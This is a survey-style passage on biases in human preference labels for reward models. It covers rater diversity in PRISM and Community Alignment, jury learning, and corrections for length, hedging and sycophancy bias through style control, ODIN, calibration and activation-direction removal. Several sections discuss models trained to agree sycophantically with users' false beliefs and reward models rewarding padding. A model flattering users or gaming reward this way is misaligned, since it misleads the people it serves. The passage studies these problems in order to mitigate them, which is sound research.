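If a developer draws n raters at random, their average bias typically differs from the common part, b̄, by about s/√n, where s is the typical size of the personal part. If b̄ is 0.6 and s is 0.3, the average typically differs from 0.6 by about 0.09 with ten raters and about 0.01 with a thousand. Adding raters brings the average closer to 0.6 but doesn't reduce the bias they share.

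Recruiting raters from a different population changes the average bias, b̄, only if the new raters' average bias differs from it. Suppose three groups of equal size have biases of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, which average 0.6. Adding a fourth group of the same size with a bias of 0.1 lowers the average to 0.475. Adding one with a bias of 0.6 instead would leave the average unchanged, even if its members differed greatly from the others in age, religion or language.

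Even a small reduction in bias can change which answer the reward model scores higher. Suppose the short correct answer is 0.5 better in quality than the long wrong one, and the biases above apply to the difference in length. With three groups, the learned gap is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so the wrong answer scores higher. With the fourth group, the gap is +0.025, so the correct answer scores slightly higher. If the starting model writes both equally often, ideal training at β = 10 produces the correct answer 56% of the time with the fourth group, compared with 27% without it.

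The average would reach zero only if the fourth group had a bias of −1.8, which means choosing the shorter of two equally good answers 86% of the time. The group also has to supply enough of the labels to change the average much. If the raters with a bias of 0.1 contribute only 5% of the labels, the average falls from 0.6 to 0.575.

### What PRISM measured

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries through the online platform Prolific. They matched the UK and US samples to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender, and recruited the remaining participants through 33 smaller single-country studies to spread them across world regions.

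Participants filled in a survey and then talked to language models about subjects they chose, including some that were controversial or important to them. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening prompt, and the participant scored every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Kirk and colleagues deliberately gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good.

The ranking of the models depended on who scored them. Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and Llama-7b ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. Some of this may be chance, since the rankings also varied considerably between random samples of 100 participants. People from different regions may also have asked about different things.

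Kirk and colleagues then simulated having panels of 100 Americans choose a single model. All-male panels tended to choose models that the whole US sample liked less than those chosen by representative panels. All-white panels chose models that did well on average but served non-white participants worse.

These results show that raters differ in which models they like, but not whether they differ in their bias towards length. Kirk and colleagues asked the models to keep answers to 50 words to reduce the influence of length, but longer answers still scored higher. Across about 30,000 opening answers, an extra 100 characters was associated with 2.7 more points out of 100, after controlling for features such as lists and refusals. That analysis pools all the participants, so it can't show whether length mattered more in some groups than in others. It also didn't measure confidence or agreement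 with the user.

Individual scores varied widely. Three participants who received the same greeting from a model scored it 24, 100 and 1. Personal taste may explain some of this, but so may differences in how they used the slider, or the inconsistency Ghafouri and colleagues found within individual raters' scores.

### What Community Alignment measured

Diverse raters can reveal their differences only if the answers differ in ways they disagree about. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested this in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), using nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers, two of which reflected opposite values, such as religious tradition and secular reasoning.

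Preferences varied widely within every country, but the 21 language models in the study varied much less. Their English answers were mostly secular and individualistic, and matched only 41% of people's preferences. When the researchers drew four answers from a model in the usual way, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average. Asking the model to write four answers that represented diverse values raised this to 60%.

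The same problem could affect length. If all four answers are 400 words long, raters who prefer short answers can't show that preference, and recruiting more of them won't help.

Zhang and colleagues used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset. They hired 3,603 annotators in the same five countries through a labelling platform, trained them and checked that they were paying attention. The annotators made 233,319 choices, two-thirds of them in languages other than English. At least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts, and the median annotator made 67 choices.

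In a separate experiment, the researchers tested whether training methods could learn a particular set of values from the more varied answers. Models fine-tuned on ordinary answers had barely moved towards those values, but models fine-tuned on the varied ones beat the original model about 70% to 90% of the time. An AI judge, rather than human raters, supplied the labels and assessed the results, so this experiment tests the choice of answers.

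None of these analyses estimates the effect of length, confidence or agreement separately for each country. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' later figures for agreement in Community Alignment combine all five countries.

The dataset identifies each annotator, so researchers could use it to compare how much weight annotators in different countries give length. Comparing individuals would be harder. Even if all 67 of a typical annotator's choices were between a longer and a shorter answer of equal quality, researchers could estimate the weight that person gives length only to within about 0.5 either way.

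Other evidence suggests that a preference for longer answers isn't confined to English. *PARIKSHA* (2024) compared human and AI evaluators on multilingual data and found that people chose the longer answer slightly more often than chance. The tendency grew with the difference in length, then weakened when the difference exceeded 100 words. This comparison doesn't show how much one group of people differs from another.

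### Composing a jury

A developer can also change the mix of raters after collecting the labels. Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to do this in *Jury Learning*, mainly for detecting toxic comments. An ordinary classifier learns a single label for each comment, usually the majority's. Their model instead predicts how each rater would label a comment, using the text, the rater's other labels and the groups the rater belongs to.

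The developer then specifies a jury. It might have twelve members, half of them from groups that online abuse often targets. The system draws annotators who fit the description, predicts each one's verdict on a new comment and combines the verdicts. Practitioners who tried the system chose diverse juries, which changed 14% of the classifications.

A reward model could likewise average the scores it predicts for the members of a jury. With the four groups above, a developer could give half the seats to the group with a bias of 0.1 and divide the rest equally among the other three. The jury's average bias would be 0.35, compared with 0.475 if all four groups had equal shares. But no jury drawn from these groups could have an average bias below 0.1.

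The developer also needs a reason to favour that group. Its members may be better at ignoring padding, or they may undervalue useful detail, and the developer can't tell which from their choices alone. Jury learning makes explicit whose judgement counts, which suits questions such as what a community finds offensive. It requires records of who gave each label, which PRISM and Community Alignment include but HH-RLHF does not.

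### Experts, training and time

Training might reduce the common part of a bias directly. The HelpSteer2 dataset offers some evidence for this, because its annotators had training and specific guidelines, and several of them rated each item. Wang and colleagues used it to test the reward models they had trained on forum votes, alongside votes from Chatbot Arena's users and labels from GPT-4. To separate style from content, they predicted each choice with

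$$\text{log-odds that } A \text{ beats } B = a\,(r_A - r_B) + w\,z$$

Here r is the reward model's score, and z measures how the answers differ in length, lists, headings and bold text. Wang and colleagues fitted the weights a and w to the choices, then compared the result with a version with w set to zero. Including style barely changed the predictions for HelpSteer2 but changed them substantially for Chatbot Arena and GPT-4. They conclude that judgements without careful annotation are highly sensitive to style.

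This is encouraging, but w depends on the reward model's bias as well as the raters'. Suppose a is 1 and raters add 0.6 to an answer for being longer. If the reward model adds nothing for length, w is 0.6. If the reward model also adds 0.6, w is zero, although the raters are just as biased. The three sets of labels also came from different prompts and answers, so training may not explain the difference.

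Subject experts can contribute knowledge that other raters lack. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) required annotators to have a relevant degree to rate science answers and software engineering experience to rate code. It encouraged them to check claims online but banned the use of language models. An annotator who follows these instructions has a good chance of discovering that a court ruling cited in an answer doesn't exist.

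The labels in *HelpSteer3-Preference* had a weighted kappa of 0.89, which is very high for preference data. But the researchers kept only the three labels that agreed most on each item, and discarded items on which even those three differed widely. This filtering raises agreement by design, and it may favour whatever most annotators had in common.

Training raters can also add a bias. Under the guidelines, annotators were supposed to consider whether code had enough comments, which may favour longer code even when a user wants something brief. Annotators from one vendor gave stronger verdicts than those from another. The researchers suspect that the first vendor had trained its staff to do so, though easier prompts could explain the other vendor's milder verdicts.

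Selecting diligent raters isn't enough either. Hosking and colleagues hired native English speakers whose previous clients had approved all of their work. In the first experiment, more than 97% of their ratings correctly ranked a relevant answer above one written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers recruited in much the same way still missed most of the errors in assertive answers. The researchers suggest that precise instructions, several examples and knowledgeable, trained raters could partly reduce the influence of first impressions.

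Checking facts also takes time, and raters look for shortcuts. A rater who earns a fixed amount per comparison loses money by checking a citation. Hourly pay removes that penalty. Community Alignment's annotators received $28 to $90 an hour. A bonus for agreeing with other raters could make matters worse by rewarding raters for predicting the popular answer. A bonus for matching hidden gold labels would reward accuracy, but only on tasks that have them.

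### Rating answers to one's own prompts

Shapira and colleagues suggest that it also matters whether the rater wrote the prompt. They distinguish two reasons for preferring an answer that agrees with a false belief. A rater may find it more supportive without sharing the belief, or may share the belief and think the answer is right. People who rate answers to their own prompts hold the beliefs those prompts express, so the second reason applies to all of them. The researchers therefore conjecture that this arrangement produces more sycophantic rewards than independent rating does.

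Suppose people who hold a misconception favour the agreeing answer by 1.0 in log-odds, while those who know better favour the correction by 0.5. If people who write prompts based on the misconception also rate the answers, the average bias towards agreement is 1.0. If independent raters rate them instead and 30% share the misconception, the average is 0.3 × 1.0 − 0.7 × 0.5 = −0.05, which slightly favours the correction. But if 80% share it, the average is 0.7. Independent rating would therefore help less with more common misconceptions.

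Existing data on the conjecture are mixed. Chatbot Arena's users rate answers to their own prompts, and they favoured agreement with invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters. Community Alignment's annotators also wrote many of their own prompts, including every follow-up, but they slightly favoured the answer that agreed less with such claims.

In a proper test, people would write prompts stating factual beliefs that a researcher can check. For each false belief, the researcher would prepare one answer that agrees with it and one that corrects it, matched for length and tone. The person who wrote the prompt would rate both answers, as would independent raters who had separately said whether they held the same belief.

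If people who wrote a claim and people who independently believed it favoured the agreeing answer equally, shared belief would explain the bias. If the writers favoured it more, having their own claim supported would seem to matter as well. Detecting a difference of 0.3 in log-odds with 80% probability would take about 700 labels from each group, assuming each person gives one label and choices split fairly evenly between the two answers.

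The researcher could then train one reward model on the authors' labels and another on the independent raters' labels for the same pairs. Comparing how the two models score agreement on new prompts would test the conjecture about rewards. Training a language model against each reward model would show whether the difference in rewards also changes behaviour, as the amplification theorems predict for weak optimization.

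### AI raters

Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for feedback from explicit rules or AI models, which could avoid human raters' biases. But AI raters have biases of their own, and Kohli's nine judges were worth only about two independent votes. In *PARIKSHA*, AI judges favoured longer answers almost as much as people did. However, developers can easily change AI raters' instructions. Wang and colleagues compared two benchmarks that use AI judges. Arena Hard's instructions are to value concise answers and to reason before deciding, and its results followed similar trends with and without an adjustment for style. AlpacaEval's instructions are only to choose the best output, and its unadjusted results depended strongly on length. The benchmarks also use different prompts, so the instructions may explain only part of the difference.

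### Where a wider pool helps

A wider pool of raters is most useful when people want different things. In PRISM's survey, participants rated the importance of factual answers at 89 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 16. For answers that reflect the user's own values, the average was 54 and the standard deviation 26. A narrow group of raters could easily misrepresent the second preference, and might not know what people elsewhere consider polite, offensive or relevant.

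Averaging everyone's scores may still be the wrong way to use that diversity. In PRISM's US sample, even the most popular model came first only 45% of the time when it was one of four. If one community wants religious comfort after a death and another wants a secular reply, a single reward has to favour one of them or reflect a compromise that neither wanted. Kirk and colleagues designed PRISM so that developers could also use it to personalise models.

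Diversifying the raters helps less when nearly everyone shares a bias. If people in every country tend to trust a confident answer, an international panel will too. Giving raters a way to check the answer is likely to reduce the bias more than widening the pool.

Defenders of diversity can reply that a bias may look universal only because nobody has measured it in different groups. The preference for agreement varied across Bhattacharjee and colleagues' three datasets, and the preference for length varied across Bu and colleagues' Reddit forums, but these variations may partly reflect differences in what people were rating. The lack of measurements and this uncertainty are both good reasons to test different groups on the same pairs of answers.

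Finding variation between groups would help the developer detect a bias, but it wouldn't by itself make averaging effective. The three groups with biases of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 still have an average bias of 0.6. If groups give length different weights when judging the same factual answers, at least some of them must be giving it the wrong weight, and the developer knows where to spend money on gold labels. If every group has a bias of 0.6, comparing them won't reveal it.

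## Estimating a known bias and removing it from the reward

A developer can also keep the same raters, estimate how much an attribute such as length sways them, and subtract that effect from the reward. The developer can't tell from the raters' choices alone how much of their preference for longer responses is justified, so this requires either other data, such as gold labels or specially written pairs, or an assumption about what length is worth.

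### Two ways to measure the bias

The raters in the earlier example choose the better answer 78.6% of the time when it is longer and 42.6% of the time when it is shorter. In log-odds, that is 1.3 and −0.3. If the better answer always leads by the same quality q, and the extra length is always worth b, then

$$q + b = 1.3 \qquad\qquad q - b = -0.3$$

Half the sum gives q = 0.5, and half the difference gives b = 0.8. Subtracting 0.8 from the longer answer's score leaves the better answer 0.5 ahead in both cases, which is its true lead.

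Sorting the comparisons into these two groups requires gold labels. Once the developer has sorted them, more choices from the same biased raters make the estimate of b more precise. The 95% interval runs from 0.58 to 1.02 with 200 comparisons of each kind, and from 0.73 to 0.87 with 2,000.

The estimate doesn't have to be exact to correct the ranking. Subtracting anything between 0.3 and 1.3 ranks the better answer higher in both groups. If the developer subtracts less than 0.3, long wrong answers still outscore short correct ones, and if they subtract more than 1.3, short wrong answers outscore long correct ones.

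The calculation assumes that the better answer's lead is equally large in both groups. Suppose the better answer leads by 0.7 when it is longer and by 0.3 when it is shorter, perhaps because good long answers contain more. A length bias of 0.6 would then produce the same win rates, and subtracting 0.8 would remove 0.2 too much. Gold labels that record only which answer is better can't reveal this error.

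Matched pairs measure the influence of length directly. If two answers differ only in length and 69% of raters choose the longer one, the log-odds in its favor are 0.8. This method needs no gold labels, but to count the whole 0.8 as bias, the developer has to assume that the extra length is worthless. If it helps readers by 0.3 on the same scale, only 0.5 is bias.

### Adding style to the regression

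Chatbot Arena ranks language models by users' votes. Its standard ranking gives each model a strength θ and fits the Bradley-Terry model to the votes. An option called style control adds the differences in style between the two answers:

$$\text{log-odds that } A \text{ beats } B = \theta_A - \theta_B + w \cdot z$$

The term z is the difference between the answers in length, headings, lists and bold text, and w is the weight of each difference. The leaderboard estimates w and the model strengths θ together from the votes, then ranks models by θ alone. Length had the largest weight when the Arena introduced the option in 2024.

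The regression can separate style from strength because the same model writes longer answers to some prompts than to others. But when an answer is longer because it contains more substance, the adjustment also removes some of the value of that substance.

Length-controlled AlpacaEval applies the idea to an AI judge, which compares a model's answers with a fixed set of reference answers. A regression predicts the judge's verdicts from the model, the instruction and the difference in length between the two answers. Setting that difference to zero gives the win rate the model would have had if its answers were as long as the reference answers. The correction raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. But Chatbot Arena's voters may also favour longer answers, so closer agreement with them doesn't prove that the bias is gone.

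### Adding comparisons that the attribute loses

A developer can change the training data so that the reward model learns to reward an attribute less, instead of adjusting for the attribute afterwards. The simplest way is to delete comparisons until long and short answers win equally often, but this also discards information about quality. Bharadwaj and colleagues added comparisons instead.

The researchers searched the public dataset that had trained their four reward models for comparisons in which neither answer showed the attribute, such as jargon. They had GPT-4o add jargon to the losing answer, then paired the rewritten answer, still marked as the loser, with the original winner. They mixed in ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena to keep the new data from being too unusual, and trained the reward models further on the combined data.

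The models then conflicted with the human majority on 32.5% of matched pairs, down from 39.4%. Most of the improvement came from vagueness, where conflicts fell by 22.8 points, and jargon, where they fell by 17.1. Conflicts over length fell by only 3.4 points. Conflicts over lists rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, and those over sycophancy rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute both increases to over-correction, because the original models had favoured lists about as often as people did, and sycophancy less often. Average scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

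Because the attribute appears only in losing answers in the added comparisons, a reward model can always fit them a little better by penalising the attribute more. The comparisons don't show how large the penalty should be, so the developer needs a separate test. Here the test was agreement with people, which can show that a model exaggerates a human taste but not that the taste itself is mistaken.

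### Training the reward model to ignore length

ODIN, a 2024 method, trains a reward model with two outputs, one for quality and one for length. Both outputs use the same internal representation of an answer. Training fits their sum to the raters' choices while pushing the length output to correlate with the answer's length and the quality output not to. The developer then discards the length output and uses the quality output as the reward.

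ODIN measures the relation with a correlation coefficient, which captures only straight-line relations. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the real relation was curved, so they trained a small second network to learn its shape. Their method has three stages:

1. Train an ordinary reward model, including its length bias.
2. Train the small network, which sees only an answer's length, to produce a number that correlates as strongly as possible with the reward.
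3. Train the two in turn, switching every eight steps. The reward model tries to predict raters' choices without correlating with the small network's output, and the small network tries to find whatever relation with length remains.

In the third stage, the reward model's loss is

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}) + |\rho(r, f(\text{length}))|$$

where f is the small network's output and ρ is its correlation with the reward. The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped. A fixed penalty per token would therefore be too harsh on long answers or too lenient on short ones.

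Zhao and colleagues trained reward models on HH-RLHF and compared their method with ODIN and with a fixed penalty. They also used each reward model to pick the best of eight answers, and had GPT-4 compare the chosen answers with answers from the starting model. The table shows the results for reward models built on Google's Gemma2-9B.

| Method | Accuracy when raters chose the longer answer | Accuracy when raters chose the shorter answer | Average length of selected answers (tokens) | Length-controlled win rate |
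|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 80.9% | 47.6% | 179 | 62.9% |
| Fixed length penalty | 79.4% | 51.8% | 158 | 62.7% |
| ODIN | 76.8% | 56.7% | 168 | 63.5% |
| Fitted curve | 69.1% | 66.4% | 123 | 66.7% |

The fitted curve also had the highest win rate with reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B, although ODIN selected slightly shorter answers there.

Zhao and colleagues treat similar accuracy in the two groups as a sign of balance, but it isn't quite the right target when raters are biased. The raters in the earlier example choose correctly 78.6% of the time when the longer answer is better and 42.6% of the time when the shorter one is. If each case makes up half of the comparisons, a reward model that always picks the better answer would match these raters on 58% of the comparisons where they chose the longer answer and 67% of those where they chose the shorter one.

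A reward model that is always right would correctly predict 61% of the raters' choices overall. A model that had learned the raters' bias would pick the longer answer every time and correctly predict 68%. So a developer who tests a correction by how well the corrected model predicts the same raters' choices may reject a model that is always right.

### Correcting the scores after training

It is cheaper to leave the reward model alone and adjust its scores. Huang and colleagues' calibration, which they published in 2025, collects scores for many answers and estimates the typical reward at each length from answers of similar length. It then subtracts that typical reward:

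$$r_{\text{corrected}} = r - \bar{r}(\text{length})$$

Suppose answers of about 300 words typically score 1.2 and answers of about 100 words typically score 0.4. Subtracting the typical score for each length leaves 0.3 for a long answer that scored 1.5 and 0.5 for a short answer that scored 0.9, so the short answer now ranks higher. The method needs no labels and can handle a curved relationship between length and reward. Huang and colleagues reported an average gain of 3.11 points on RewardBench across 33 reward models. But like style control, the subtraction also removes any reward that longer answers deserve.

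Pooling answers to different prompts causes another problem. Recipe requests may get long answers with high scores, and questions about capital cities may get short answers with lower ones. Length and reward then rise together across the collection, even if length doesn't affect the reward among answers to the same prompt. Subtracting the typical reward for each length would penalise the longer of two equally good recipes.

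*One Bias After Another* found signs of this problem with five reward models, each of which scored 64 answers to each of 512 prompts. Huang and colleagues' calibration cut the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 across all answers, but among answers to the same prompt, the average rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. One model went from a mild preference for longer answers (+0.07) to a stronger preference for shorter ones (−0.14). The same-prompt correlation matters more for best-of-N, which compares only answers to the same prompt. On grade-school mathematics, best-of-64 accuracy fell from 62.1% to 61.2%.

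*One Bias After Another* notes that length-controlled AlpacaEval also estimates its adjustment from all the instructions together, so the adjustment may be wrong for any single instruction. This matters for results such as Zhao and colleagues', which use length-controlled AlpacaEval as the main measure of success.

### Removing a direction from the activations

*One Bias After Another* proposes correcting the bias inside the reward model. The model turns an answer into a long list of numbers, called activations, and its last layer converts them into the score. The method assumes that an attribute such as hedging shifts the activations in roughly the same direction whatever the answer says.

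To find that direction, the researchers wrote pairs of answers that differed only in the attribute, such as "The answer is 12" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12". They recorded the activations at the end of each answer, averaged them separately for the hedged and the plain versions, and subtracted one average from the other. Rescaling the difference to length 1 gives a direction p. For any new answer with activations h, the model then computes its score from

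$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

The product p · h measures how far the activations point in the hedging direction, and at α = 1 the formula removes that part completely. If the last layer computes the score as v · h, for some list of weights v, the new score is

$$r_{\text{new}} = r - \alpha\,(v \cdot p)(p \cdot h)$$

This is the same kind of correction as subtracting b × length from the reward. The activations measure the attribute, and the reward model's own weights determine how much to remove. The correction therefore adapts to the sign of the bias, which is useful because several newer reward models penalise length.

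To test for length bias, the researchers measured how often each model preferred a correct solution to a wrong one, both when the correct solution was short and when it was padded.

| Reward model | Short correct solution preferred, before → after | Long correct solution preferred, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
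| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

The correction shrank the gap between long and short solutions in every model, but it could not give a model the ability to judge mathematics. After the correction, DeBERTa did no better than guessing on either kind of solution, so its earlier 83.7% had depended on length alone.

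The method also worked for best-of-64 selection. It reduced the average size of the correlation among answers to the same prompt from 0.10 to 0.04 and raised math accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. On AlpacaEval, it improved the length-controlled win rate for four of the five models but lowered it for AllenAI's.

The correction also reduced the penalty for hedging. Before it, adding a hedge to the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 9 to 31 points. Afterwards, the effect ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 4. In mathematics, the Skywork Llama model had scored a plain wrong answer above a hedged correct one 73.5% of the time, and this fell to 32%. But the model also went from preferring the plain version of a correct answer every time to preferring it 60% of the time.

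A related test shows why the strength α matters. The researchers appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured the correlation between the label each model preferred and whether the model was right. Full removal of the confidence directions raised the correlation for Skywork's Qwen 8B from 0.18 to 0.39. For the Skywork Llama model, full removal lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13, while half-strength removal left it unchanged. At α = 1.5, the correlation was close to zero for both models. Their preference for confident labels had contained some useful information, and removing too much of that preference over-corrected.

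Results were more mixed for position bias, where a reward model's score for the right option depends on its place in a list. On multiple-choice mathematics, the typical spread in accuracy between positions fell from 28 points to 4 for DeBERTa but stayed at about 8 for the Skywork Llama model. Removing the length, hedging and position biases together lowered average accuracy on a general benchmark only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

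Sycophancy was hard to remove cleanly. The researchers found a direction that separated agreeing with a user's suggested answer from disagreeing, and removed it. On one set of reasoning tasks, Skywork's Qwen 8B then switched from a right answer to the user's wrong one 16% of the time, down from 36.5%. But when the model would have been wrong by itself and the user suggested the right answer, it picked that answer 17% of the time, down from 57%. For AllenAI's model on mathematics, removing the direction increased the rate of switching to the user's wrong answer from 76% to 89%.

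These results make sense because the direction represents agreement rather than error. Removing only the harmful agreement would require the activations to distinguish agreement with a false claim from agreement with a true one. A simple classifier trained to tell the two apart scored between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same kind of classifier scored between 0.84 and 1 for length.

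*One Bias After Another* also classes a preference for the writing style of particular language models as resistant. To measure it, the researchers calculated how probable each answer was under one language model compared with nine others, and correlated the result with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, but some reached 0.2 to 0.4. The evidence for resistance is less direct here because the classifier scored only 0.66 to 0.85 for style, so no single direction captured it well to begin with.

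### The smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from growing

If a developer knows that a user's belief is false, they can penalize a model for agreeing with it without risking punishing correct answers. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that would stop training from making a model more sycophantic.

Let m₁ be the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ the average over its corrections. Ideal training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀. Subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing answer divides m₁ by e^(βλ), so training now multiplies the odds by

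$$\frac{m_1}{m_0}\,e^{-\beta\lambda}$$

The odds stay the same when this equals 1, which gives

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

If m₁ is smaller than m₀, training already reduces agreement and the penalty is zero. The penalty lowers the reward of every agreeing answer by the same amount, so training still favours better-written answers, both among those that agree and among the corrections. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all models that agree no more often than the starting one, the penalised model is the closest, in KL divergence, to the one training would have produced without the penalty.

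If every agreeing answer scores 0.3 above every correction, the penalty needed is 0.3 at any optimization strength. Otherwise it depends on the optimization strength, β. In the earlier example with nine mildly flattering answers for each dangerous one, agreeing answers had the lower average reward, so very weak optimization needs no penalty. The penalty needed is 0.30 at β = 1 and 0.38 at β = 5. A penalty set for weak optimization would therefore be too low if the developer then trained harder.

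The penalty prevents sycophancy from increasing but doesn't reduce existing sycophancy. A model that agreed with false beliefs half the time before training would still do so afterwards. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would also be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues derive a single penalty for all prompts that express a false belief, which holds agreement steady only on average. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

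This correction depends on a detector that can recognise agreement during training. The detector must identify the user's belief, even when it is only implied, as in "why do all these so-called experts lie about climate change?" It must also detect whether the answer endorses that belief, including through selective framing, and distinguish mild endorsement from neutrality. Because the detector measures only agreement, the developer needs to know separately that the belief is false. Shapira and colleagues suggest using an AI judge, a small trained classifier or a measurement of the model's activations as the detector.

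The detector must also stay reliable as training changes the answers. Suppose it misses the fifth of agreeing answers that endorse the belief most subtly. With a reward gap of 0.3 and a penalty of 0.3, ideal training at β = 10 would still raise agreement from 50% to 83%. Most of the trained model's answers would be subtle endorsements that the detector misses.

### Giving suspect choices less weight

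Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, correct the choices instead of the reward. They add a weight w to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\bigl(w\,(r_A - r_B)\bigr)$$

This weight, often called the rationality parameter, describes how closely choices follow the reward. Developers usually fix one value for all comparisons. Horter and colleagues set it separately for each choice:

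$$w = \sigma\bigl(k\,(t - D)\bigr)$$

D is an AI judge's estimate of the probability that the choice reflects a cognitive bias, t is a threshold, and k controls how sharply the weight falls as D passes t. With t = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with D = 0.1 gets a weight of 0.98 and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02.

The estimate applies to the answer the rater chose, not to the whole question. In one problem, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cared about social justice, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second, although it can't be more probable than the first. This method gives the correct answers nearly full weight, whereas discarding the question would lose them too.

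Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of questions designed to trigger such biases, one of 205 questions and the other of 30,000. They simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. Models trained with the weights chose the unbiased answer significantly more often than models trained without them, and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

With three biased choices for every correct one, the learned ranking is correct only if a correct choice gets more than three times the weight of a biased one. The result therefore depends mostly on how well the judge identifies biased answers. The researchers helped it by using 20 annotated examples of each bias to reverse its verdicts where it systematically picked the wrong answer as biased. They also chose t and k to separate correct from biased answers on validation questions.

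The weights can correct a ranking without recovering the true gap. In the earlier example, 42.6% of raters choose the short correct answer and the true gap is 0.5. If their choices get a weight of 0.98 and the others get 0.02, the best-fitting gap is 4.4, because the reward model learns almost entirely from choices the judge approved. This exaggeration is harmless if the judge is right, but if the judge is wrong, the reward model learns an exaggerated version of the judge's bias.

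These questions also have textbook answers. An AI judge can apply the rule that two conditions together can't be more probable than either one alone, but no such rule determines how long or warm an answer should be.

### Attributes that nobody has named

To use any of these corrections, a developer must suspect a bias, be able to recognise it in an answer or a choice, and have decided that it deserves no reward. Even then, it is hard to show that the correction worked. *Reward Bias Substitution* reviewed 30 published works on such corrections and found none that reported enough evidence to rule out over-correction or a shift to another bias.

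Some methods search for attributes instead of starting with a list. Movva and colleagues' *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to represent each pair of answers with a few features from a large set. A language model then describes each feature, and a regression estimates how much that feature affects raters' choices. The paper reports, for example, that Reddit users favoured jokes and informality while the annotators of HH-RLHF and PRISM disliked them, and that Chatbot Arena's users tended to vote against refusals.

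The measure of model style in *One Bias After Another* is less specific. It can detect that a reward model favours answers that resemble one language model's writing, even if nobody has listed the habits that make up that style. But a developer who learns only this doesn't know which habit to correct, or whether that habit makes the answers better.

A search can identify what raters reward, but the developer must still decide whether raters are right to reward it. A user may vote against a refusal because they wanted something harmful or because the model refused a reasonable request, and someone has to read the prompt to tell which.
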